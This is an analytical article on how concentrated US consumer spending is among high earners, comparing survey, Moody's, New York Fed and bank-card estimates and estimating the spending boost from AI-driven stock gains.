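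Levy's "must" is slightly too strong, because high earners do not always save more than others. The Fed study of the 1990s boom found that the top fifth's saving rate had dropped to −2.1% by 2000, below everyone else's. But that was at the height of the internet bubble, and the rate was still far above −22%. If the top tenth today received 36% of income and had the same saving rate as the top fifth did in 2000, its share of spending would be about 38%.

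In normal years the CE supports Levy's claim about saving. In 2025 the middle fifth of households spent 88% of its pre-tax income, the next fifth 73% and the top fifth 56%. Taxes explain part of the decline, but the gap between the middle and the top is still wide. The ratio is unreliable for the lowest fifth, which reported spending twice its income.

Equitable Growth finds that the top tenth's share of personal income rose by 2.1 percentage points between 2000 and 2024. If saving habits did not change, its share of spending should also have risen by about two points. The official surveys show no such rise, but they could have missed a change that small over 24 years. Two points is also far less than the ten-point rise that Zandi reports for the top fifth since the run-up to the internet bubble.

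All of this depends on the top tenth receiving 36% of income. If it received 46%, it could account for 45.8% of spending and still save about 4% of its income.

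## Why the estimates differ and what range is credible

The survey and Moody's estimates of the top tenth's share of spending are 23 percentage points apart. They differ in what they count as spending, which households they cover and how much income they attribute to the top tenth. Some of these differences change the estimated share by only a point or two, and others by as much as ten.

### What counts as spending

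The CE leaves out more than 40% of PCE, partly by design and partly because it misses spending it is meant to capture. Sabelhaus, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Consumer Expenditure Survey Representative by Income?*, compared only the categories that both sources cover. The CE captured 88% of PCE in those categories in 1992 and 75% in 2010.

The spending that the CE leaves out by design barely affects the top tenth's share. *The Polarization of Personal Saving* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2024) ranked households by disposable income and divided all of PCE among them. In 2017 the top tenth accounted for 21.4% of PCE but only 14.3% of health care services, most of which insurers and the government pay for. Leaving those services out would raise the top tenth's share to just under 23%, about the same as in the CE. Its highest share of any category was 27.5%, for recreation services, so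 no choice of which categories to count could raise its overall share to 45.8%.

The interest payments and transfers that Moody's adds are small compared with PCE.

### Who answers the survey

Unreported spending is a more serious problem, because rich households may account for most of it. This is hard to check, since the survey doesn't record the income of households that refuse an interview. The CE sample for 2007 and 2008 had 83,366 households, of which 61,546 took part. Sabelhaus and colleagues assigned every household, whether or not it took part, the average income on tax returns from its zip code. They then sorted the households into 100 groups by that average.

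In most zip codes, between 70% and 80% of households took part in the BLS survey, and the zip code's income made little difference. Participation was 66% in the richest 5% of zip codes and 80% in the poorest 5%. The people who took part in rich areas also seem to have been the less rich residents. Reported incomes averaged 114% of the zip code figure over the whole sample, but less than 74% in the richest 2% of zip codes. BLS gives some answers extra weight to make up for refusals, but at the time it based those weights on region, household size, race and home ownership, which left the gap at the top almost unchanged.

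The study also compared the CE's incomes for 2006 with three other sources, leaving out capital gains:

| Source | Households with $100,000 or more | Their total income | Compared with the CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 18.9 million | $3.1 trillion | |
| Current Population Survey | 22.1 million | $3.8 trillion | +22% |
| Tax returns | 16.1 million | $4.1 trillion | +32% |
| SCF | 20.4 million | $4.9 trillion | +59% |

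The SCF has only 8% more households with incomes above $100,000 than the CE, but those households have 59% more income. So the CE mainly lacks people whose incomes are many times $100,000.

Sabelhaus and colleagues estimated that including these people would raise total spending in the survey by 16%, which is perhaps half of the shortfall. This assumes that they spend 61% of their income, as CE households with $100,000 or more did.

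If the top tenth today accounts for $22.90 of every $100 of spending in the survey, plus all of the extra $16, its share rises to roughly $38.90 out of $116, or about 34%. This is too high in one respect, because an income of $100,000 in 2006 put a household in the top sixth, so some of the extra spending would fall outside the top tenth.

The other half of the shortfall must come from people who took part and reported too little. If everyone underreported by the same proportion, the shares would stay the same. If the rich underreported by more, their true share could be above 34%. The study could not settle this, but it gave a good reason to distrust the spending that rich households report. If they saved as much as the CE implies, they would own far more than wealth surveys show.

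The missing spending could also hide a trend. Leaving aside a change in how BLS makes the comparison, the share of comparable spending that the CE captured fell by about ten points between 1992 and 2010. If all of that extra loss came from the top fifth, the survey would have hidden a rise of about six points in the group's share. That extreme assumption allows for the four-point rise that the Dallas Fed found, but not for Zandi's ten-point rise.

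Since 2014, BLS has used tax data on income to adjust for households that refuse to take part in its survey, but this probably helps only a little. A similar correction by Sabelhaus and colleagues raised estimated average spending by 0.2%, because it gives extra weight to the less rich residents of rich areas and cannot add the people who never took part.

### How much income the top tenth receives

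The two cases differ most on income. Hoham and Yang put the top fifth's share of income at about 47% in the CE and 60% in the SCF, and they suggest that the CE therefore underestimates the concentration of spending.

The CE misses income at the top, but 60% is still hard to accept as the top fifth's share of disposable income. BEA starts from a survey that has the same trouble with rich households and corrects it with tax data, yet it put the share at 47.8% in 2017. The Congressional Budget Office puts it at roughly half of disposable income.

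One reason for the gap is that the SCF measures money income, while household income in the national accounts also includes Medicare, Medicaid and employers' health insurance premiums, which are spread far more evenly than pay or dividends. Suppose these benefits make up $12 of every $100 of disposable income. If the top fifth gets 60% of the other $88 and a fifth of the $12, it has about $55. The residual method applies the SCF's 60% to the whole $100, which gives the top fifth about $5 too much.

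Capital gains may be another reason the estimates differ. The SCF's usual measure of income includes gains from selling assets, so Sabelhaus and colleagues had to remove them for their comparison. Hoham and Yang do not state whether they did the same. If they and Zandi left the gains in, they applied the rich's share of income including capital gains to an income total that excludes them.

Taxes explain only part of the difference between the estimates. In 2017 the top tenth received 36.0% of personal income, paid 56.3% of the taxes and was left with 33.1% of disposable income, a loss of about three points. Zandi's estimate fell by a similar amount, 3.4 points, when he corrected his treatment of taxes. The drop in Levy's figures is much larger, and most of it probably comes from government benefits, which make up a sixth of personal income. The top tenth gets only 8% of those benefits.

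### A check that anyone can run

Any estimate of the top tenth's spending share implies a saving rate, and most people have some idea of which saving rates are believable. The check needs three numbers:

- *c*, the top tenth's share of spending
- *y*, its share of disposable income
- *s*, the national saving rate

Call the nation's disposable income 1. Households as a whole spend 1 − s, so the top tenth spends c(1 − s) out of an income of y. The fraction of its income that it saves is therefore

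top tenth's saving rate = 1 − c(1 − s) ÷ y

The same reasoning gives the rate for everyone else:

other nine tenths' saving rate = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s) ÷ (1 − y)

The table uses a national saving rate of 4% and the two ends of Levy's range for the top tenth's share of disposable income. Equitable Growth puts that share at 36%, so the columns for 37% are more realistic.

| Top tenth's share of spending | Top tenth saves (y = 37%) | Others save (y = 37%) | Top tenth saves (y = 30%) | Others save (y = 30%) |
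|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9% (CE) | 41% | −17% | 27% | −6% |
| 30% | 22% | −7% | 4% | 4% |
| 35% | 9% | 1% | −12% | 11% |
| 40% | −4% | 9% | −28% | 18% |
| 45.8% (Moody's) | −19% | 17% | −47% | 26% |

Zandi's figure fails this check at both ends of the range, because it implies that the top tenth spends 19% or 47% more than it receives. The CE figure does almost as badly, though people usually apply the check to Zandi's. The CE figure implies that the top tenth saves 41% of its income and that the other nine tenths spend 17% more than theirs every year.

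The national saving rate matters much less than the income share. Even if the rate were 6% instead of 4%, Zandi's estimate would still imply that the top tenth spends 16% more than its income.

### The official estimates of saving

BEA and BLS publish saving rates by income group that come from data on both income and spending. The rates for 2023, from BEA, are even more lopsided than the ones the CE share implies:

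| Income group | Saving rate |
|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | −134.2% |
| Bottom fifth | −80.1% |
| Top fifth | 35.1% |
| Top tenth | 46.6% |
| Top 5% | 61.4% |
| Top 1% | 85.7% |

A saving rate of −134% means the bottom tenth spends $2.34 for every dollar of income. Gindelsky and Martin found that the whole bottom half of households had negative saving, and that this pattern held from 2004 to 2022 apart from a brief improvement during the pandemic.

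No large US survey records both income and spending well, so the two economists combined two surveys. They sorted the households in each survey into tenths by income, counting only the types of income that both surveys collect. They then assigned each household in the income survey the spending reported by one household in the spending survey. The two households had to be in the same tenth, both own or both rent their homes, and have similar demographics and sources of income.

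This matching works poorly for the very rich, because within a tenth it does not depend on how much a household earns. In 2017 the top 1% by income had an average disposable income of $1.3 million and average spending of $222,000, while average spending for the whole top tenth was about $220,000. The richest 1% very likely spend more than the rest of the top tenth, so the procedure probably gave them typical top-tenth spending, which would also explain the 85.7% saving rate. If the top 1% spent half its income instead, the top tenth's share of spending would rise from 21.4% to about 24.5%.

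The formula chosen for the richest spenders adds more uncertainty. Gindelsky and Martin report that, when BLS ranks households by spending, lowering the formula's shape parameter from 2 to 1.7 would raise the top 1%'s share of spending by over three percentage points.

Saving at the bottom is negative partly because of how the national accounts define income. The accounts count pension contributions, and the interest the fund earns, as income when they occur, so they do not count the payouts as income later. A retired couple living on a pension therefore appears to spend more than its income. Gindelsky and Martin expect that including retirement income would raise household income by 5–10%, with the largest effect at the bottom.

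Some households counted as poor are probably not poor. In the CE data, about one household in a hundred is in the bottom fifth by income and the top fifth by spending. Nearly half of these households are 65 or older, 59% have a bachelor's degree, and 72% own their home. Among households in the bottom fifth for both, 8% have a bachelor's degree and 33% own their home. The first group is more likely to be well-off people who underreported their income or live on their assets than poor people who spent heavily.

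Gindelsky and Martin defend the general pattern by citing an OECD study that used the SCF and also found negative saving in the poorest two fifths, even though it counted capital gains and retirement income. The study is good evidence that many low-income households spend more than they receive, but much weaker evidence that the top tenth saves nearly half of its income.

### The reply from capital gains

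Zandi's answer to the saving-rate check, from an interview with Fortune (2026), is that when wealth rises, people spend more of their income and also spend "the cash generated from capital gains realizations". Disposable income excludes this cash but subtracts the tax on it.

Suppose a couple earns $500,000 and pays $130,000 of tax on it. They also sell shares at a gain of $400,000 and pay another $80,000 of tax on the gain. Their disposable income in the national accounts is $290,000, because both taxes are subtracted but the gain is left out. If they spend $350,000, their saving rate appears to be −21%. Counting the gain, they had $690,000 after tax and spent about half of it.

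The tax part of this argument is correct, but the effect is small. Even if a quarter of the tax that the top tenth paid in 2017 was on capital gains, adding it back would raise the group's share of disposable income only from 33.1% to 34.4%.

The cash from the gains themselves could be much larger. If an economy has $100 of disposable income and the top tenth has $37 of it, the group has to spend $44 to match Zandi's figure. It could cover the missing $7 by selling assets, but only if it also spent every dollar of its salaries, interest and dividends. If it saved a tenth of its cash, it would need about $12 of gains, which is more than the $10.50 it received in interest and dividends in 2017. Gains that large are possible in a boom year, but the rich seem unlikely to spend so much of them every year.

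More fundamentally, capital gains explain only how the top tenth could fund its spending. The other nine tenths would still have to save 17% of their income. Some saving by ordinary workers is plausible, because the accounts credit them with their employers' pension contributions, but 17% is not credible for a group that includes most retirees and nearly all of the poor, in a country that saves 4%.

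The capital-gains argument shows that the top tenth can have negative measured saving, as the top fifth seems to have had in 2000, but it does not make the 45.8% estimate credible.

### Between 30% and 40%

The most defensible range for the top tenth's share of spending is about 30% to 40%, and the lower half fits the evidence best.

The lower end of the credible range is about 30%. If the top tenth receives 36% of disposable income and saves 20% of it, it accounts for 30% of spending, and the other nine tenths spend 5% more than their income, a gap that pension withdrawals could cover. A share much below 30% would need either more saving at the top than wealth surveys support or more overspending by everyone else than pensions can explain.

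For the upper end, if the top tenth has 37% of disposable income and saves nothing, it accounts for 38.5% of spending. A share of 40% is possible, because the official data may still miss some income at the top, and each extra point of income share adds about one point to the spending share. To reach 45.8%, the top tenth would need 44% of disposable income if it saved nothing, and more if it saved anything.

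The survey evidence also fits this range. Correcting the CE for its missing rich households gave a share of at most about 34%, although the true share could be higher because of underreporting by the rich households that did take part.

Advisor Perspectives concluded that the Moody's figure is probably too high and the BLS figure too low, and that there was little basis for saying more. The saving-rate check supports a somewhat more specific range, but that range depends on a judgment that the top tenth saves between nothing and a fifth of its income. If the top tenth saves 30%, the bottom of the range falls to about 26%. For the top fifth, which receives half of disposable income, the same saving rates give a spending share between about 42% and 52%, also between the CE's 39% and Zandi's 60%.

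If the top tenth of households accounts for 35% of spending, its average household spends nearly five times as much as the average household in the rest of the country. The ratio is less than three using the CE figure and more than seven using Zandi's.

Better data could narrow the range, and the most useful step would be to link the CE to tax returns. This would show whether the people who report low incomes and high spending are really poor. Gindelsky and Martin cite a 2023 project by Hong, Meyer and colleagues that linked CE responses to administrative records, so this is feasible. Linking would not add the people who refuse to take part in the survey. For them, Sabelhaus and colleagues suggest sampling rich households at a higher rate, as the SCF does, and adjusting better for refusals.

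Bank and card records would help capture forgotten purchases, since CE respondents have to remember several hundred kinds of spending over three months. Because rich households often have accounts at several banks, researchers would need to combine the records of many banks and match them to tax data.

Horwich suggests tracking spending by wealth as well as by income, which would be the most direct test of Zandi's reply. If households with large shareholdings and modest incomes spend far more than their disposable income, rising asset prices pay for a good deal of consumption.

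## Whose spending has grown fastest since 2018

Growth in spending is easier to measure than the top tenth's share of it, because errors that stay in proportion from year to year cancel out. So sources that are no help in estimating that share can still show whether high earners' spending has grown faster than other people's. Most show that it has since 2023, though the gap varies a lot between sources and seems to have narrowed somewhat in 2026.

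### The New York Fed's panel

The most detailed evidence is in the New York Fed's *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), which uses data from 200,000 volunteers in Numerator's consumer panel. Numerator weights the panel to match the census population. The study covers retail spending except on cars, because car sales swing too much. Since January 2023, the panel's total has closely tracked the Census Bureau's monthly retail sales, but this doesn't test the split by income.

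The researchers put households into three bands by yearly income: less than $40,000, $40,000 to $125,000, and more than $125,000. They compare each band's average spending, adjusted for inflation, with its level in January 2023. Each band has its own price index, which combines price changes in each city for categories such as food, clothing and gasoline, weighted by each category's share of the band's retail budget in the CE.

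A hypothetical example shows why each income group needs its own price index. Suppose the price of food and gasoline rises 10% and the price of everything else rises 2%. If low earners spend 60% of their retail budget on food and gasoline and high earners spend 40%, prices rise 6.8% for low earners and 5.2% for high earners. If both groups then spend 8% more dollars, low earners buy 1.1% more goods and high earners 2.7% more. The indexes miss differences in inflation within a category, though. If cheap brands of cereal rose more in price than expensive ones, low earners' real spending grew less than the study estimates.

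Axios reports that over the 38 months to March 2026, real retail spending rose about 7.6% for high earners, about 3% for middle earners and just over 1% for low earners. That is about 2.3% a year for high earners and 0.3% for low earners. Most of the gap opened in 2023, shortly after pandemic aid to low- and middle-income households ran out. Low earners' spending fell below its starting level and returned to it only in mid-2024.

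The New York Fed concludes that high earners have driven the recent growth in retail spending. If they account for half of all retail spending and low earners account for 15%, the growth rates above imply that about three quarters of the growth came from high earners.

Within the top band, spending grew faster at higher incomes, up to $250,000. Households above that level did not fit the pattern, which the researchers attribute to their heavy spending on services that Numerator covers poorly, such as high-end restaurants, education and insurance. The panel is therefore weakest for the households that matter most to the Moody's estimate.

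### The objection to fixed income bands

A reader commented under the study that fixed income bands would produce a K-shaped pattern on their own, because a household on $38,000 that gets a big raise leaves the bottom band. Spending in that band can therefore never rise much, while the top band has no ceiling. The authors replied that they had checked and found similar results over such a short period using fixed percentages of households. They added that a top group defined by percentiles has no ceiling either. Households that move up are usually poorer than the others in the band they join, which lowers its average and should make the top band's growth look slower.

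The reply seems right about the top band. If high incomes follow a Pareto curve, like the one BLS assumes for the biggest spenders, a 10% rise in everyone's income would push more households over the $125,000 line without changing the average income above it. So fixed bands hide growth at the top as well as at the bottom, and it is hard to say where they hide more.

Education is a useful check because few adults' education level changes. An earlier post from the New York Fed (2026) splits the same panel by whether the respondent has a college degree. From January 2023 to December 2025, real retail spending rose 6% for graduates' households and about 4% for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one between income bands, partly because many graduates earn less than $125,000.

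The figures by income have also changed between releases. In February 2026 an Associated Press story in Newsday put growth since 2023 at 2.3% for high earners, 1.6% for the middle band and 0.9% for low earners. Three months later the same panel's figures were 7.6%, 3% and 1%. A few months of extra data can hardly explain that difference, so the starting point or the method must have changed as well. High earners led in both releases, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

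### How the starting date changes the story

January 2023 is close to the best starting point for finding a K-shaped split, in which spending grows faster among high earners than low earners. The New York Fed found that spending grew faster among lower earners for most of the period from 2018 to early 2022. Their pay was rising quickly, and the government was sending them money. Axios' *Spending climbs among the rich, as everyone else's debt rises, study says* (2025) describes a similar pattern in Boston Fed credit card data. Spending by people who earned less than $39,000 jumped in 2021 and 2022 and has grown only modestly since, while spending by those who earned $120,000 or more kept climbing.

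Suppose, for illustration, that low earners' real retail spending rose 20% between 2018 and January 2023 and high earners' rose 12%. With the growth since then, both groups would now be just over a fifth above their 2018 levels. The K-shaped split since 2023 would then reflect high earners catching up with low earners' growth since 2018.

Horwich analyzed the same Numerator panel in a review for the Minneapolis Fed and reached a much less dramatic conclusion. Starting in 2020 and without adjusting for inflation, Horwich found that spending grew 29% for low-income households and 36% for high-income ones. Horwich called the K-shaped trend subtle, if it exists at all, and noted that the gap had been mostly stable since 2023.

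Horwich and the New York Fed reach different conclusions from similar figures. High earners' spending rose relative to low earners' spending by about 5% on Horwich's figures and about 6% on the New York Fed's. A gap of that size looks small next to growth of 30%, most of which is inflation, but large next to growth of 1%.

A gap of 5% or 6% also changes the distribution of spending only slightly. If high earners did half of all retail spending in 2020, and everyone else's spending had grown as slowly as low earners' did, the high earners' share would have risen to 51.3%.

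A K-shaped split in spending can also appear in data that start in 2021, not only in data that start in 2023. In *K-shaped Economy or Not*, Routh and Shy (2026) used a payments survey covering 2021 to 2025 and found that the top two fifths of households by income increased their spending substantially faster than the bottom three fifths, both in total and on groceries and other necessities. Both groups spent more in 2025 than in 2021.

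### Wealth, prices and pay

*Explaining the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), a companion New York Fed study by the same researchers, compares three possible causes of the gap and concludes that wealth and inflation explain it better than wages.

Their evidence on wages comes from the Atlanta Fed, which tracks how much individual workers' hourly wages change over twelve months. The lowest-paid quarter of workers had the slowest wage growth over the past year, but they had the fastest in parts of 2023 and 2024, when the spending gap was opening. Wages alone therefore can't explain the gap.

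Inflation fits the timing better. Low-income households have faced higher inflation than other households since late 2022 because they spend a larger share of their money on things whose prices have risen a lot. The gap has varied. The spring edition of the New York Fed's *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* (2026) describes above-average inflation for low- and middle-income households as a reversal, which it attributes partly to the rise in gasoline prices since March. By August, inflation was 0.6 percentage points higher for low-income households than for high-income ones. An annual gap of that size from January 2023 to March 2026 would account for about two of the six points between the groups' spending.

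Wealth also rose fastest at the top. From the first quarter of 2023, the real net worth of the top 1% by income grew by more than 25%, mostly because of financial assets, while that of the middle 40% grew by less than 10%. Wealth growth matches spending growth well for high earners but less well for other groups. The net worth of the bottom fifth grew slightly faster than that of the middle 40%, yet low earners increased their spending the least.

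The study presents these trends together but does not estimate how much each contributed. It also leaves out a cause that the first study mentions, the end of pandemic aid, which cut low earners' incomes but not their wages.

David Tinsley, an economist at the Bank of America Institute, disagrees about wages. He told CFO Brew (2026) that wage growth has traditionally been "the biggest driver" of the K, and that from the spring of 2025 pay growth slowed for low-income households and sped up for high-income ones. Much of this disagreement is about dates, since the bank saw no widening gap in its own customers' spending until mid-2025, when pay growth diverged, while the New York Fed is explaining a gap that opened in 2023.

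The New York Fed divided retail spending into necessities, meaning food and gasoline, and "luxuries", meaning everything else except cars. Real spending on luxuries rose from its January 2023 level in all three income bands, while spending on necessities fell in most. This does not fit neatly with the idea that poor households are cutting back to the basics, although "luxuries" here include cheap T-shirts as well as designer handbags.

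### Moody's, bank cards, Stripe and the CE

Moody's estimates show the widest gap in spending growth between the top tenth and everyone else. Horwich reports that, by those estimates, the top tenth's spending grew 62% before adjusting for inflation between the third quarters of 2020 and 2025, nearly twice as much as any other group's. That is about 10% a year. If everyone else's spending grew by a third, the top tenth's share of the total rose by about five percentage points in five years, far more than is possible under the New York Fed's figures.

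Some of the 62% increase is a recovery from the lockdowns, when well-off people couldn't spend money on travel and restaurants. Moody's averages four quarters, so its starting figure, for the third quarter of 2020, includes that period.

Its recent figures are also erratic. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, spending grew a little over 4% for the top tenth and about 3% for other groups, before adjusting for inflation. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, it grew 6.5% for the top fifth, according to Pringle, which implies about 2.5% for the other 80%. Only the top fifth's spending outpaced inflation over that year. The gap therefore widened from about one percentage point to four in six months. The switch from the top tenth to the top fifth explains little of this. Noise in the Fed's quarterly accounts is a more likely cause than a sudden change in behavior.

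The CE shows nothing like this. Horwich found no consistent pattern by income in its results for 2022 to 2024. In 2024 the top tenth spent less than in 2023, even without adjusting for inflation, while the lowest fifth spent nearly 4% more. The one-year fall at the top is weak evidence, because BLS interviews about 2,000 households in the top tenth, and a few more or fewer big spenders can shift the average.

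Stripe, which processes payments for businesses, can sort transactions by the average income of the customer's zip code. Its chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, found that the share of payments from high-income zip codes rose in 2025 but lost all of that gain in January and February 2026, Advisor Perspectives reports. According to Traders Union's *Spending in lower-income areas outpaces top ZIP codes, Matthew Klein notes*, later Stripe data showed spending growing faster in poorer areas than in the richest ones.

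Every one of these sources leaves out something that could change the answer:

| Source | What it tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | Retail purchases by income band | Cars, most services, much of what the richest households buy |
| Moody's | Income minus estimated saving | Any record of actual purchases |
| Bank of America | Card spending by its own customers, in income thirds | Most rent, some very large purchases, people who use other banks |
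| Stripe | Payments by zip code | Rich people in poor areas and the reverse, businesses that use other processors |
| CE | What households say they pay out of pocket | Many of the richest households, the current year |

The K-shaped split between rich and poor also starts in a different year in each source. It begins in 2020 in the Moody's series, in 2023 in the New York Fed's panel and in 2025 in Bank of America's card data. If one steady process were driving the split, it should have appeared in all three at about the same time.

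### The narrowing in 2026

Bank of America's figures for card spending growth changed quickly in 2026. The table shows how much card spending per household grew from a year earlier, without adjusting for inflation. The October 2025 figures come from the Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2025), the January figures from PYMNTS's *Households Navigate Higher Costs With Smarter Spending*, and the July figures from the August issue of *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026).

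| | Lower third | Middle third | Higher third | Pay growth, lower third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.7% | | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| January 2026 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| July 2026 | 5.4% | 4.9% | | 5.2% |

The bank called this "the great convergence" and said that spending growth was now similar across income groups, except for the top 5%. It had been more cautious in the June issue of the Bank of America Institute's *Consumer Checkpoint* (2026), which warned that the soccer World Cup might explain some of the first sharp narrowing of the gap, in May.

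Lower earners' spending and after-tax pay began growing faster at the same time, which supports Tinsley's view that pay drives the gap, at least among the bank's customers. Borrowing could account for some of the change. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reports economists' warnings that credit use may be masking the real picture. In the bank's data, more customers in every income group were paying off their cards in full, but slightly more were also making only the minimum payment. *K-shaped wealth gap pauses for first time in three years* (Randall, 2026) reports that the divide in consumers' financial health, as measured by the credit bureau Equifax, also narrowed slightly in the second quarter.

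The bank's report and the New York Fed's September update to its *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators (EHIs)* (2026) can both be right, even though the update, with data through August, says a K-shaped economy "persisted" in retail and gasoline spending. The bank measures growth over the past year, while the New York Fed measures the gap that has opened since January 2023. If high earners are 6% ahead and low earners' spending starts to grow one percentage point a year faster, the gap will take about six years to close.

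The bank's figures include inflation, and gasoline alone added 0.7 points to the 5% growth in its customers' spending in July. Gasoline takes a larger share of a small budget, so the price rise probably inflated low earners' growth the most. Clay Ramsay, a researcher at the University of Maryland, argues in Xinhua's *Affluent Americans drive retail growth amid high inflation* (2026) that lower earners spend more dollars because they buy the same things at higher prices. In the same article, the economist Dean Baker says that real wages are falling, which is hard to reconcile with pay growth of 5.2% at the bottom unless lower taxes account for much of that growth.

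Xinhua's main evidence that spending by the rich is still growing fastest comes from American Express, whose customers are relatively affluent. Spending on its cards rose 8% in the third quarter, and airline spending rose 13%. These totals can include spending by new cardholders, so they can't be compared directly with Bank of America's figures for spending growth per household.

The clearest evidence of convergence so far comes from holiday spending. In the week of Thanksgiving and Black Friday, holiday spending per household on Bank of America cards grew 5.8% for the lower-income third, 5.1% for the middle third and 4.9% for the higher-income third, according to CFi.CN's *低收入者引领假期消费增长 逆转K型经济格局* (2026). High-income households had led in 2024 and 2025. But if prices are still rising 0.6 points faster for low-income households, only about 0.3 points of their 0.9-point lead over high-income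 households reflect faster growth in the amount they buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z and millennials will make up half of holiday spending*, reports Mastercard's view that higher prices account for about half of the growth in holiday spending, and Bank of America data showing more shoppers switching to cheaper options than at any time since 2021.

Spending growth among the top 5% never converged with that of other groups. In July their card spending was still growing faster than everyone else's, even though their pay growth had slowed as the effect of the year's bonuses faded. Bank of America attributes the faster spending growth to the stock market, which had risen nearly 20% in a year.

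## How AI stock gains feed the spending of rich households

Bank of America says a rising stock market is paying for the spending of the top 5%. Investors expect large profits from AI and bid up the shares of companies likely to make them. Rich households own most of those shares and spend part of the gain. How much they spend depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) out of stock wealth, the extra yearly spending that follows from one more dollar of shares. Most recent estimates put it between 1 and 4 cents.

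### Who owns the stocks

The table shows the percentage of stocks and mutual funds that each group of households, ranked by wealth, owned in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the percentages come from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), which takes them from the Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA). The split within the top 1% is based on dollar amounts from two FRED series, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) and *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026).

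| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 23.6% | $13.3 trillion |
| Next 0.9% | 26.6% | $15.0 trillion |
| Next 9% | 37.2% | $20.9 trillion |
| Next 40% | 11.5% | $6.5 trillion |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $0.6 trillion |

*AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the top 1% of households held 51% of stocks and the bottom half held less than 1%. In the year to March 2026, the richest 0.1% added $2 trillion to their stock holdings, more than three times the value of the stock the bottom half owns.

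These figures leave out stocks in workplace retirement accounts, which are spread more evenly. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles own 26.6% of stocks and mutual funds but only 10.6% of the money in these accounts, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026).

The figures for 2026 are also projections. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed forecasts each group's share for quarters after the latest Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF). The Fed did not release the 2025 survey until October (Federal Reserve, 2026), so shares published before then probably rest on the 2022 survey, which predates most of the AI rally.

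### The Fed's estimate of the wealth effect

The most useful study of the last step is *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, by Federal Reserve economists Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025). National income and wealth predicted consumer spending well until about 2012. The paper tries to explain why, from 2012 to 2019, people spent about 4.5% less than that relationship implied, even though wealth was rising fast.

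Their starting model assumes that households spend all their government transfers, a fixed fraction of their other income, and a small fraction of their wealth:

spending = transfers + a × (disposable income − transfers) + b × wealth

In data from 1964 to 2011, *a*, the MPC out of non-transfer income, is 65 cents per dollar, and *b*, the MPC out of all wealth, is 3.5 cents. So households with $100 of non-transfer income and $600 of wealth spend $65 out of that income and $21 out of wealth, on top of their transfers. If their wealth rises to $700, they spend another $3.50 a year.

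When Beach and colleagues allowed *b* to change in 2012, it fell from 3.3 cents to 2.7 cents. To find out why, they split wealth into two parts, that of the top fifth of households by income and that of everyone else. An extra dollar of wealth raised the top fifth's spending by 0.8 cents and the other households' by 7.5 cents. The national MPC is the average of the two, weighted by how much wealth each group owns. The Dallas Fed's figures for the top fifth's share of wealth, 61% in the 1990s and 71% since 2020, show how this works:

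- 1990s: 0.61 × 0.8 + 0.39 × 7.5 = 3.4 cents
- 2020s: 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 7.5 = 2.7 cents

As wealth shifted to people who spend little of it, each dollar of wealth led to less spending. The shift accounts for 94% of the fall in the marginal propensity to consume between 1989 and 2019 and 89% of the spending shortfall after the 2008 recession.

Beach and colleagues also estimated the MPC by type of wealth. It was just over 5 cents per dollar for housing and just over 1 cent for stocks. Almost half of the difference arises because the rich own most of the stocks, while housing is spread more widely. So an AI boom adds to stock wealth, which produces less spending per dollar than housing wealth.

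The estimates come from quarterly national totals, not from data on individual households. In the 2010s the top fifth's share of wealth rose while spending was weak, and a regression on totals will tend to show the rising share as the cause of the weak spending, whatever the true cause. Beach and colleagues acknowledge that 7.5 cents is relatively large and do not claim to have ruled out other explanations.

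### From AI profits to demand

Erhan Bayraktar, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, combined the ownership figures with these MPCs to estimate how much demand AI profits create. The starting point is a dollar of capitalized AI profit, meaning a dollar that expected profits from AI add to share prices today. The top tenth of households by wealth gets 87.4 cents of it and everyone else 12.6 cents:

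0.874 × 0.8 + 0.126 × 7.5 = 1.6 cents of extra spending a year

The calculation combines stock ownership for the top tenth by wealth with marginal propensities to consume (MPCs) for the top fifth by income. This mismatch hardly matters, because the top fifth by income happens to own about 87% of stocks too, and matching the groups correctly gives 1.7 cents. A bigger problem is that the 7.5-cent figure covers all the wealth of ordinary households, much of it in their homes. The Fed's direct estimate for stocks is lower, at just over 1 cent.

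Bayraktar then asks whether AI is currently adding to demand or reducing it. For each dollar of capitalized profit, the calculation starts with the 1.6 cents, adds half a cent for wider pay gains, and subtracts 2.5 cents for pay lost by workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. The total is −0.36 cents, which suggests AI is slightly reducing demand. But the two pay figures are assumptions, so this conclusion has less evidence behind it than the 1.6 cents does. The total becomes positive if exposed workers lose 2.1 cents instead of 2.5.

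The paper also models a full economy with automation, in which households differ in skill and wealth. The price of capital is fixed in this model, so it has no stock market and can't show the effect of a rally. Ownership alone has little effect on total consumption in the model. Raising the share of automation profits that belongs to domestic households from zero to 60% increases it by only 1.5%.

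### What the record gain of 2026 is worth

The stocks that US households own directly or through funds and retirement accounts rose in value by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fed data reported in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026). This was the largest quarterly gain on record and brought the total to $74 trillion. Consumer spending is about $22.5 trillion a year, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Chinn, 2026).

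| MPC out of stocks | Who uses it | Extra spending a year | Share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Beach and colleagues (roughly) | $107 billion | 0.5% |
| 1.6 cents | Bayraktar | $171 billion | 0.8% |
| 2 cents | Zandi | $214 billion | 1.0% |
| 4 cents | Oxford Economics | $428 billion | 1.9% |

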